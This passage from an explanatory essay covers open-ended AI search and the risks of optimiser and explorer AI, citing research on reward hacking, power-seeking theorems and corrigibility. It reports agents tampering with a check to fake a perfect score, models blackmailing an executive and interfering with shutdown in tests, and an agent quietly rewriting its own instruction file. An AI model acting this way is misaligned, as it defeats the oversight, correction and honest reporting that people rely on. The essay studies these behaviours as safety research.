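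After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A leading open agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The improvements were sensible but ordinary, such as the ability to replace part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model pick the best attempt.

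Some of these improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8% on Polyglot, barely more than the first agent's 35.6%.

### Does exploring beat hill-climbing?

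To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions:

| Version | What the search builds on | Which agent makes the change | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive, by the rule above | That agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best agent so far | That agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification | Any agent in the archive | Always the first agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
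| No archive | The latest working agent | That agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did very badly, but it isn't a hill-climber, because it builds on the latest agent even if that agent is worse than earlier ones. One bad change can therefore spoil everything that follows. The greedy version is a hill-climber, and the full system beat it by about 10 percentage points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, which is the best evidence here that exploring adds something.

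The history of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why keeping weaker agents can help. Two of its ancestors scored below their parents, but each later had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A greedy search would have dropped both, although it might have found another route to a high score. The two agents resemble Lehman and Stanley's stepping stones, with the benchmark score as the misleading objective.

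The comparison has weaknesses. A gap of 8 points on 50 Polyglot tasks is only four tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was consistent across runs. But they report no repeated runs for the altered versions, and the greedy one may have been unlucky. A full run on SWE-bench also cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive and without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. More money might not have closed the gap, since the version without self-modification improved early and then levelled off.

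Luck can also affect which agent a search like this selects. If the loop tests many agents on a few tasks and picks the highest scorer, it will tend to pick one that happened to do well on those tasks. The best Polyglot agent dropped from 38.0% on the sample to 30.7% on the full set, while the first agent scored about the same on both. Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem in two other systems that design code around a language model. Both selected designs that did worse on new mathematics questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

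These noisy scores might explain part of the greedy version's disadvantage. If an agent scores well by luck, a greedy search will keep building on it, while a search that spreads its attempts across many agents loses less. If noise is the explanation, exploring helps because the scores are unreliable, and a greedy search with more careful tests might catch up. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of noise from the effect of stepping stones.

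An archive helped here, even though simple sampling did so well on mathematical bounds. This may be because a language model can write a complete circle-packing program in a single answer, whereas the best agents depended on a series of changes, each tested before the next. An archive is more useful when each step builds on earlier ones. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also differed in their models, tasks and budgets.

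Open-ended search did not stop agents from gaming their score. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by interfering with the check for false claims, without fixing the problem. Gaming was more common when agents could see the checking code.

### The successors

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the scores of the agent and all its descendants, rather than by its own score alone (*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, 2026). An agent that solves few tasks can therefore rank highly if its descendants are excellent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew the true value of this measure could imitate Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine.

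This blurs the contrast between exploring and optimising. If someone could measure how useful an agent will be as a stepping stone, building on the most useful one would be ordinary optimisation, and there would be no need to try weak agents in case they led to better ones. In practice, the search has to estimate usefulness from the descendants produced so far, so it must still try some agents before their usefulness is known.

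Other successors change different parts of the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. Improvement at other tasks may not carry over in the same way. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by letting the system also rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. Group-Evolving Agents (2026) combines material from different branches of the archive. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) adds a reviewer that gives agents feedback before the full test. The reviewer, which helps guide the search, evolves along with the agents, but the final test stays the same.

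Some systems improve one agent at a time instead of evolving a population. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) has the best agent so far make the next change, an approach that Zhang and colleagues' greedy version imitates. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Letting a model judge what is interesting

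All these systems need a benchmark to optimise. A search without one needs another way to select which new things are worth keeping. Numerical measures of difference tend to fail in open environments, as the maze without outer walls showed. The battery company, for example, could keep changing a salt's concentration from 1.01 to 1.02 to 1.03 for ever, and each recipe would count as new.

*OMNI: Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness* (2023), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, proposes using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People find it hard to define what makes a task interesting but easy to recognise an example. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may have picked up some of that ability, and would probably classify 1.02 as a dull variation on 1.01. OMNI uses the model to steer a learning agent towards tasks that are both worthwhile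 and learnable.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has a model invent the tasks and write the code for their environments. The archive soon becomes too large for the model to read at once, so it is shown only a few related tasks when it invents a new one. A model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. The paper likens this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature.

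This arguably brings back an objective, because the search now keeps whatever a model rates as interesting, and that model learned from people what counts as interesting. The system could therefore be an optimiser after all, and it might learn to produce tasks that only sound interesting. According to Zhang and colleagues, OMNI and OMNI-EPIC themselves argue that measured objectives tend to go wrong in this way, so the method could suffer from the problem it was meant to avoid.

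The objection is correct that human taste guides this search, but it guided the earlier ones too. People chose the behaviour descriptions for novelty search, and visitors to Picbreeder chose every picture. But this taste doesn't set an end point for the search. The judge compares each task with the archive, so a task that was interesting in the first round may be boring in the hundredth. As with natural selection, we could predict the next few steps but little beyond them.

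A more serious worry is that a single judge might be too narrow. Picbreeder had many visitors with different tastes, and a picture survived if any one of them liked it. If one language model makes every decision, its blind spots affect the whole search. In chemistry, it could reject a stepping stone like the crescent that led to Picbreeder's skull, because people have never written about why it would be interesting. Researchers could test this by repeating the same search with a different judge each time and checking whether the runs reach different kinds of discovery.

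### Recursive Superintelligence

In May 2026 the company Recursive Superintelligence launched with a plan to combine open-ended search and self-improvement on a large scale. Its leaders include Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind and a co-author of the paper by Hughes and colleagues. The company had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It intends to build AI that improves AI, an idea Socher had summarised in January as "AI is code, and AI can code" (Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026)). It later intends to automate other sciences in the same way.

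The company had published no concrete technical results when it launched, but it has since presented a system that automates a cycle of AI research. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports record results on the NanoChat autoresearch, NanoGPT speedrun and SOL-ExecBench benchmarks. In the speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time.

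Such results could be useful, since faster training saves money on almost everything an AI company does. But the speedrun is scored automatically by time, and the contest's designer decided what counts as progress. A record shows that a system can optimise well, which is little evidence for the company's larger claim that open-ended algorithms will "drive endless innovation". To support that claim, the system would have to keep finding worthwhile problems that nobody had given it.

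An open-ended loop may stop after its first round if the AI can't tell whether what it has made is good or bad (Der Spiegel, 2026). Researchers can avoid this by using only tasks with automatic tests, as in AlphaEvolve and the speedrun, but that limits what the search can discover.

### Optimiser, explorer or both?

As with the electrolyte AI, the same language model could drive either kind of search, depending mainly on the scorer, the archive and the rule for choosing what to build on.

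Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is better modelled as an optimiser or an explorer depends on what we want to predict. To predict what the best agent will be like after 80 rounds, we should assume that the search optimises for benchmark score. That assumption often gives the wrong answer about which agent the search will modify next, because it may pass over its best agent for one it has rarely modified. Even then, it chooses the rarely modified agent because that agent might lead to a higher score. It doesn't favour unusual agents for their own sake, as a curiosity-driven search would, because it has no measure of how unusual an agent is.

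OMNI-EPIC is closer to a true explorer, because its archive of tasks can keep growing in directions nobody chose. As in POET, though, each agent trains to succeed at its own task.

In the systems with the most impressive results, people still do much of the exploring. The experts who worked with AlphaEvolve spent months deciding what to ask for, and the largest improvement to the uncertainty inequality came from changing the question. For this reason, Gideoni and colleagues describe current systems as having only a "confined form of open-endedness". A loop that could rewrite its own questions and scorers would be much more of an explorer. But it could also raise its scores by setting itself easier questions, so its designers would still need a way outside the loop to tell whether it was making progress.

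## What are the dangers if advanced AI is an optimiser?

A search loop that raises its score by setting itself easier questions wastes its owner's money, but a highly capable optimiser with the same habit could do far more damage outside a benchmark. The usual argument for expecting such damage is that somebody makes the small mistake of giving an AI an incomplete objective, the AI exploits the omission, and it then resists people's attempts to correct it. The evidence that AIs exploit such omissions is much stronger than the evidence that they resist correction.

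### A small error and a thorough search

The number of charge cycles a battery survives is a sensible objective for most electrolytes. But suppose one recipe in 10,000 makes a dead cell appear to keep charging, perhaps by coating a sensor in the test equipment. A chemist who tries ten recipes has about a 0.1% chance of finding one like this. An AI that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and it will rank that recipe first because no real battery scores as well. An objective that worked for human engineers for years can therefore fail as soon as a stronger optimiser uses it.

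*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes several real cases of misspecified objectives. One agent was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it turned the red brick upside down.

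A model can also learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks, the system has given every living person several tumours, because that is the quickest way to run trials.

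Thorstad doubts that errors like the tomato agent's will grow into errors like this. That agent had no information except its reward, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained why.

This makes Russell's story less likely as he tells it. But GPT-4o was answering a question about an obviously monstrous plan, and a model's stated preferences don't reliably predict how it acts on real tasks. A model can also correctly identify what its developers meant and still do what training rewarded. The more plausible danger is that a model will detect that its score differs from what people want and pursue the score anyway.

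### Why people might be unable to correct it

If the battery company notices that the winning recipe is fake, it can repair the sensor and run the search again, so the mistake becomes a catastrophe only if something prevents the repair.

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a capable agent would have reasons to prevent people from shutting it down or changing its goal. Whatever its final goal, it is more likely to achieve that goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and acquires more resources and better technology. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The claim that very different final goals make the same means useful is called instrumental convergence. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that most of these means are forms of power, in the sense of an ability to influence what happens.

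The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built an argument on this idea. As Thorstad presents it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents that want what we intend than to build agents that don't but still look good enough to deploy.
4. Some of those misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
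5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

In Carlsmith's original version, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so we can multiply their probabilities. If each were 80% likely, the conclusion would be about 26% likely. Somebody can therefore find every premise likely and still think the catastrophe is unlikely, though a 26% chance of losing everything would be terrible.

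Thorstad focuses on the third and fourth premises. He distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

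The comparison with people helps only if the AI has other concerns to hold it back. An AI that cared only about charge cycles would have no scruples to weigh against them. So whether training tends to produce such an AI matters more than whether power is useful.

### Keeping options open

Suppose the electrolyte AI can either let the company switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others: a longer-lasting battery, a cheaper battery or a heat-storage material. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution.

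Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. Being switched off is therefore best one time in four, and staying on is best three times in four. If staying on left n outcomes open, it would be best with probability

n / (n + 1)

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result for reinforcement learning. It doesn't require independent draws. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. In 18 of them, the highest value belongs to an outcome that requires staying on.

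The general theorem compares two parts of an environment that an agent can enter, where one part offers everything the other does, once we relabel the outcomes, and possibly more. Under certain conditions on how the two parts connect, at least as many reorderings of any set of rewards will favour the larger part as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues use "tend to" in this sense when they write that optimal policies, the rules for choosing actions that collect as much reward as possible, "tend to" keep options open.

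They also define power as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being there. V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that has been switched off has a power of 1/2, because it is stuck in one state. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3.

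Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If we replace its usual scoring with arbitrary rewards for what appears on the screen, then for most such rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will still avoid the ghosts, even without an instinct for survival. Being caught leaves the agent with a single frozen screen, while surviving keeps thousands of possibilities open.

### From options to power over people

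The theorem concerns optimal policies, but trained models are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many decision procedures that can be pointed at different outcomes by changing their settings, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Such a procedure can make mistakes and still favour the larger set of options.

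Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained policies will also tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. This condition is important because it may not hold. Turner later argued, using the example of a rubbish-collecting robot, that reward strengthens behaviour without necessarily becoming the model's goal.

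A more serious difficulty is that nobody draws an AI's goals at random. Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the road and robbing her. If we swapped the values he gives to those outcomes, he would favour robbery, but this doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out as he did. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the number of orderings that favour a crime, but it would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

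He also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose we replace the switched-off state with a "Dreamland" of harmless mental states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on still offers three outcomes, then by the same calculation the agent would choose Dreamland nine times in twelve. This reasoning implausibly implies that we could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states to Dreamland.

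An intelligent agent would probably see all those states as much the same, but that means we need to know what the agent cares about before we count them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't show how hard it is.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. The three-in-four result arises because the AI can choose again after it stays on. If one of the three outcomes were instead picked at random after it stayed on, random desires would favour staying on only half the time.

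Keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the agent has random desires and sticks to the plan it chooses, it will probably play roulette, because many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option.

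Gallow does find a tendency for agents to keep their present desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose an agent will later choose between A and B, but changing its desires now would make it choose A. It could keep its desires and choose A, keep them and choose B, or change them and choose A. If we draw the value of each of these three histories from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so keeping the desires is best two times in three.

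*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. This may be correct about rationality, but it doesn't remove the danger. An agent that wants more charge cycles next year can still foresee that a new goal would produce fewer, and can act to prevent the change.

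Tarsney explains when the argument from power can be used to predict an agent's choices. If one choice gives an agent every possibility that another does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. The agent may even accept a loss or a risk to get the extra possibilities. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

Suppose an AI faces four possible outcomes. It can either eliminate one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An AI that likes every outcome except one prefers to eliminate that one, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes. An AI that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Ranking the two choices by how much power they give therefore can't predict what both AIs will do.

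The difficulty largely disappears if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, enough to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Such power would help with nearly any goal. Tarsney adds that an AI might still not seek power if doing so had serious drawbacks or if its prospects were already good. The argument is much less useful for predicting what an AI would do in a world with many strong competitors.

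An agent can also have power without taking it from others. If a group of friends will each accept any pizza topping that another suggests, each of them has complete power over the order. People and an AI whose aims differed would be less accommodating. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from others.

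I think the theorem refutes the claim that only a machine with human instincts would resist being switched off. It doesn't establish how likely a real AI is to resist, and estimating that requires evidence about trained models.

### What models have done in tests

In the best-known tests, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another scenario, models could pass confidential files to a competitor.

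The researchers designed the scenarios to leave few harmless ways of avoiding replacement, which made blackmail obviously useful. The 96% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. It also doesn't show why the models did it. Models still attempted blackmail when the researchers removed the assigned goal and told them that the replacement would have the same aims. They may have learned a preference for survival, or they may have been completing the kind of story in which a threatened AI fights back.

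*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios to test whether a particular way of reasoning about ethics would reduce harmful actions. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, models either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. The method therefore had no harmful behaviour to reduce. This is encouraging, but the scenarios had been public for a year, and models may handle a familiar test better than a new one. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

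Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, used more ordinary situations. They gave ten models command-line tasks and checked whether a model broke its instructions in a way that would help with many goals, such as by preserving itself. They used eight versions of the set-up, varying conditions such as monitoring, the stakes, and whether an honest route to success was available. The researchers scored the results with programs that checked the computer's final state, and also reviewed records of the models' actions.

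Such behaviour was rare across 1,680 runs, although most models showed some of it. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. This concentration suggests that training and circumstances matter a great deal, and that developers may be able to reduce power-seeking. If it followed from capability alone, we would expect it to be spread more evenly among capable models and tasks.

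Reinforcement learning might make the problem worse by rewarding models for getting results. Perez and colleagues (2023) used questionnaires to compare the stated preferences of models with different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises their results as showing that models with more of this training stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Larger models also expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals.

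That result is limited because a questionnaire doesn't show what a model will do, and because training on human approval differs from training that rewards a finished program or a correct proof. A better test would take copies of one model saved before, during and after the second kind of training, and give each the same unfinished task and the same instruction to stop. If the later copies ignored the instruction more often, and differences in ability couldn't explain it, that would be good evidence that the training caused it.

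The same paper describes a 2026 experiment in which some models with access to tools interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism in their environment while trying to finish a task. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) argues that such behaviour occurs because a system that has tools and understands its situation is pursuing a goal, and that no survival instinct is needed to explain it. This explanation fits the shutdown experiment well, because the models still had work to do, but it fits Lynch and colleagues' scenario without an assigned goal less well.

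*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for inconsistent decisions instead. For example, we could ask a model whether a company should replace an old system with a better one, first telling the model that it is the old system and then that it is the new one. If the model recommends whichever system it is told it is, it is biased towards itself, since the quality of the two systems hasn't changed. The model might still be playing a part, so the bias would not prove that it had a lasting goal of survival.

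Agents under test in 2026 also reached real outside systems while pursuing their test objectives, which makes it hard to dismiss all the laboratory results as artificial. But *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of models exploiting badly specified objectives, growing evidence of goal misgeneralisation, and no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. The paper suggests that current systems are probably not yet sophisticated enough for such power-seeking. That may be true, but we would also see no examples if the theory of power-seeking were wrong. Only tests on more capable models can show which explanation is correct.

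### A lasting goal or one task pursued too hard?

An AI doesn't need a goal of its own to ignore an instruction or damage a computer. It may only need to care too much about finishing its present job. Some of the more serious dangers require an aim that survives from one job to the next:

| Behaviour | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a faulty score | A task pursued too hard |
| Blocking a shutdown until the work is finished | A task pursued too hard |
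| Reaching outside systems to meet a test objective | A task pursued too hard |
| Blackmail to avoid replacement | A task could be enough, but the version without an assigned goal needs another explanation |
| Behaving well in training to protect a different goal | A goal that lasts beyond training |
| Gathering power over many years | A lasting goal, or one task that takes years |

Most of the evidence concerns behaviour that a task alone could explain. Such behaviour can still do harm, as when an agent damages a hospital's computers to finish a ten-minute job. But the agent's reason for causing harm ends with the job, and people can repair the agent before giving it another. An AI with a lasting goal might anticipate the repair and hide the problem until people could no longer correct it.

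The distinction matters less for a job that lasts for years, because money, access and freedom from interruption would help with that job too. In Turner and colleagues' theorem, the discount factor γ plays a similar role to the length of the job. When γ is zero, only the next reward counts, so future options are worth nothing to the agent. They become more valuable as γ rises and the agent looks further ahead.

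### Making an optimiser safer

The most direct remedy is to improve the objective. The battery company can add a penalty for poisonous gas, check the winning recipes with separate equipment, and ask chemists to look for suspiciously good results. But these corrections fix only the errors that people notice, and a thorough enough search may find others. Important objectives therefore need repeated checks by people or instruments that the AI can't influence.

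The company can also limit how hard the AI optimises. Suppose it collects all the recipes a competent chemist might propose, ranks them by measured cycles, and has the AI pick at random from the top 1%. Researchers call a system like this a quantiliser. If one recipe in 10,000 gets a falsely high measurement, the AI has at most a 1% chance of picking such a recipe, even if they all rank in the top 1%. An AI that always takes the highest score would pick one nearly every time. However, the quantiliser will usually miss the best genuine recipe, and it can't invent one that no chemist would propose.

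A fixed target, such as 2,000 cycles, also reduces the incentive to keep searching, but doesn't remove it completely. An AI trying to maximise its certainty of reaching the target could use more and more equipment to check its result. Limits on time, money and access help if the AI can't change them. Keeping tasks short helps too, but is least suitable for the long projects that customers would most like to hand over.

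The third remedy is to make the AI willing to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility. Russell has proposed leaving it uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide. Suppose the electrolyte AI thinks its plan for a factory is equally likely to be worth 10 to the company or to cost it 20. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

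If the company can review the plan and will stop it only if it is bad, the expected value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The AI therefore does better by letting the company stop it. But if it becomes certain that the plan is worth 10, and thinks the company would cancel a good plan one time in ten, a review is worth only 9, so the AI would have a reason to avoid it. For the AI to keep accepting reviews, it has to stay uncertain about the plan's value and keep treating people's objections as evidence about what they want.

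Thornley has suggested using preferential gaps, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. An AI might have no preference between being switched off early and being switched off late, but still prefer better batteries to worse ones when the length of the run is the same. It would then work hard while it was on, but would not give up anything to delay being switched off. Developers would have to train these preferences into a model and check that they persist in unfamiliar situations.

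*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* tries a more direct intervention on a small language model. It gives the model invented shutdown scenarios in which it must answer "keep" or "stop", then tests whether changing the model's internal signals can make it accept shutdown more often without altering its answers on other subjects. The paper cautions that answering "keep" doesn't show that the model wants to survive. Answering "stop" is equally weak evidence that a more capable agent would leave its own off switch alone if it could reach it halfway through a long job.

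## What are the dangers if advanced AI is an explorer, and would curiosity protect us?

If the battery company is worried about an optimiser, it can ask what the count of charge cycles leaves out. It has less to inspect with an explorer, because nobody has said what the search should produce. Some of the explorer's discoveries may be dangerous, and the search itself may do damage. Some people still consider an explorer safer than an optimiser, because they think a curious machine would want to keep humanity around.

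### From the designer's hopes to the agent's desires

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designer hopes for, the incentive that drives the search, and what the resulting agents want. An open-ended search can go wrong if the incentive doesn't match the designer's hopes or if the agents want something other than what the incentive rewards. If the battery company rewards its AI for unusual recipes, for example, the reward has nothing to do with batteries, and the resulting agents may come to want neither better batteries nor unusual recipes.

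Both gaps would appear in biological evolution if somebody had started it to produce a beneficial general intelligence. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with that goal, and the intelligent beings that evolved have desires of their own.

Safety researchers usually want to close the gap between an AI's incentives and its goals. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the gap may be desirable in open-ended search. People, for example, pursue love, justice and creativity, which would look like waste to anyone ruthlessly maximising the number of human offspring. They could do so because they were able to question their inborn desires and build institutions for other ends.

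This is a weak reason for optimism about AI, because we judge our own drift from our original incentives by the values that drift gave us. An AI that drifted from its original incentives might approve of the result too. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the outlook is better if moral realism is true, meaning that some ethical claims are objectively correct, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. Philosophers have not settled whether moral realism is true, and an agent could also recognise a moral truth without caring about it.

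### Does endless novelty bring endless danger?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety research must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of an open-ended system as one whose output stays novel and learnable. Their main worry is that such a system is unpredictable by definition. However well we understand its output today, it will eventually produce something harder to predict. Guidance that worked early on may stop working as the system and its environment change, and a system that was aligned with human values when tested may not stay aligned.

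They express the problem as a safety certificate that fails later. Let h(A) be the harm an artifact A does, and Mₜ what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and the observer accepts an artifact if this is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some times t < t′ < t*,

Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε

Suppose a safety officer at the battery company accepts recipes with an estimated risk of up to 1 injury per million cells. In March, she estimates the risk at 0.2 for April's recipe and 3 for December's. Approving April's recipe gives her no grounds for approving December's, but the same would be true at a factory that changed its products once a year.

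The formula also misses the more dangerous case, where the observer underestimates the harm. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so the officer already expects the December recipe to be dangerous and can refuse it. She would be in much more trouble if she had expected the recipe to injure 0.2 people per million and it then injured 3. To capture that failure, the formula would have to compare her estimate with the actual harm, or with what she would estimate after learning more.

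Neither version follows from novelty, because h does not appear in the definition of open-endedness. A system can be open-ended and almost harmless, like a program that endlessly composes new and instructive chess problems, or perfectly predictable and dangerous, like a factory that makes the same landmine every day. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that their certificate for alignment requires a separate account of human values. Novelty does make harm harder to rule out when the system works with something dangerous, such as chemicals or other people's computers.

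Their argument also understates the limits of unpredictability. The novelty condition concerns an observer who stops learning, but the learnability condition requires that an observer who keeps studying the artifacts gets better at predicting later ones, which is what a safety officer needs. She may also be able to predict whether an artifact will be harmful without knowing what it will be. For example, she can't predict which recipe will appear in December, but if every recipe contains only water and table salt, she can be fairly sure that it won't explode.

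Their examples come from OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. In one reported incident, an agent managing an email inbox ran short of working memory, discarded an instruction to ask before acting, and began deleting messages. Its user could not stop it remotely. The agent was pursuing a task, so this serious failure is evidence about optimisers that lose their constraints. A case that fits the argument better is an agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, a change nobody noticed for two weeks.

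Sheth and colleagues also worry about traceability. Small differences early in an open-ended search can grow until two runs have little in common, so a researcher investigating why a dangerous artifact appeared may be unable to reproduce it. But if the search saves every candidate and its parent, researchers can trace the artifact's ancestry. They could trace Picbreeder's skull image back through 74 generations, even though nobody could expect to breed it again from scratch. Such a record doesn't show what would have prevented a dangerous artifact, however.

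Open-ended search can also take a lot of computation. FunSearch needed about a million rounds to discover a useful new rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, and nobody could have predicted when it would succeed. If an explorer does succeed, it may make discoveries faster than people can check them. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in one day give an idea of how much there could be to check. Sheth and colleagues fear that people would lose influence over the direction of science, and that misleading results would gradually become accepted.

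### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that an open-ended system must trade off speed, novelty and safety, so that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". They draw this as a triangle but don't prove it. Their evidence is that OpenClaw reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public library of add-ons grew past 5,400 and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. One case of growth outpacing security doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

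When the capacity for checking is fixed, safety trades off against speed and novelty, but better methods of checking can relax the trade-off. Suppose the company's chemists can examine 50 recipes a day and the AI produces 100. The company can slow the AI down, use unexamined recipes, or ask for more familiar ones that take half as long to examine. But if it buys equipment that tests 100 recipes a day just as reliably, it gains safety without losing speed or novelty.

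### An agent that has to try everything

An agent can also destroy itself by exploring. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without this assumption.

They consider agents that come with an ambitious guarantee. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value V of a policy is the weighted average of its expected future rewards, with later ones counting for less. An agent with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

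V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as its history h grows, where V* is the best value anyone could achieve from the agent's present position. Those last few words make the guarantee weaker than it sounds. An agent that has blown up its laboratory can still satisfy it, because nobody could do any better from the rubble.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. Under this assumption, any event the agent might cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops meeting recognisable situations in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call losing access to it "incapacitation". They compare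 this with a mental hospital that takes away patients' pens, since a person with no means of self-harm has lost many other abilities too.

Imagine that the electrolyte AI has such a guarantee and that its laboratory has a red button. The proof then works roughly like this:

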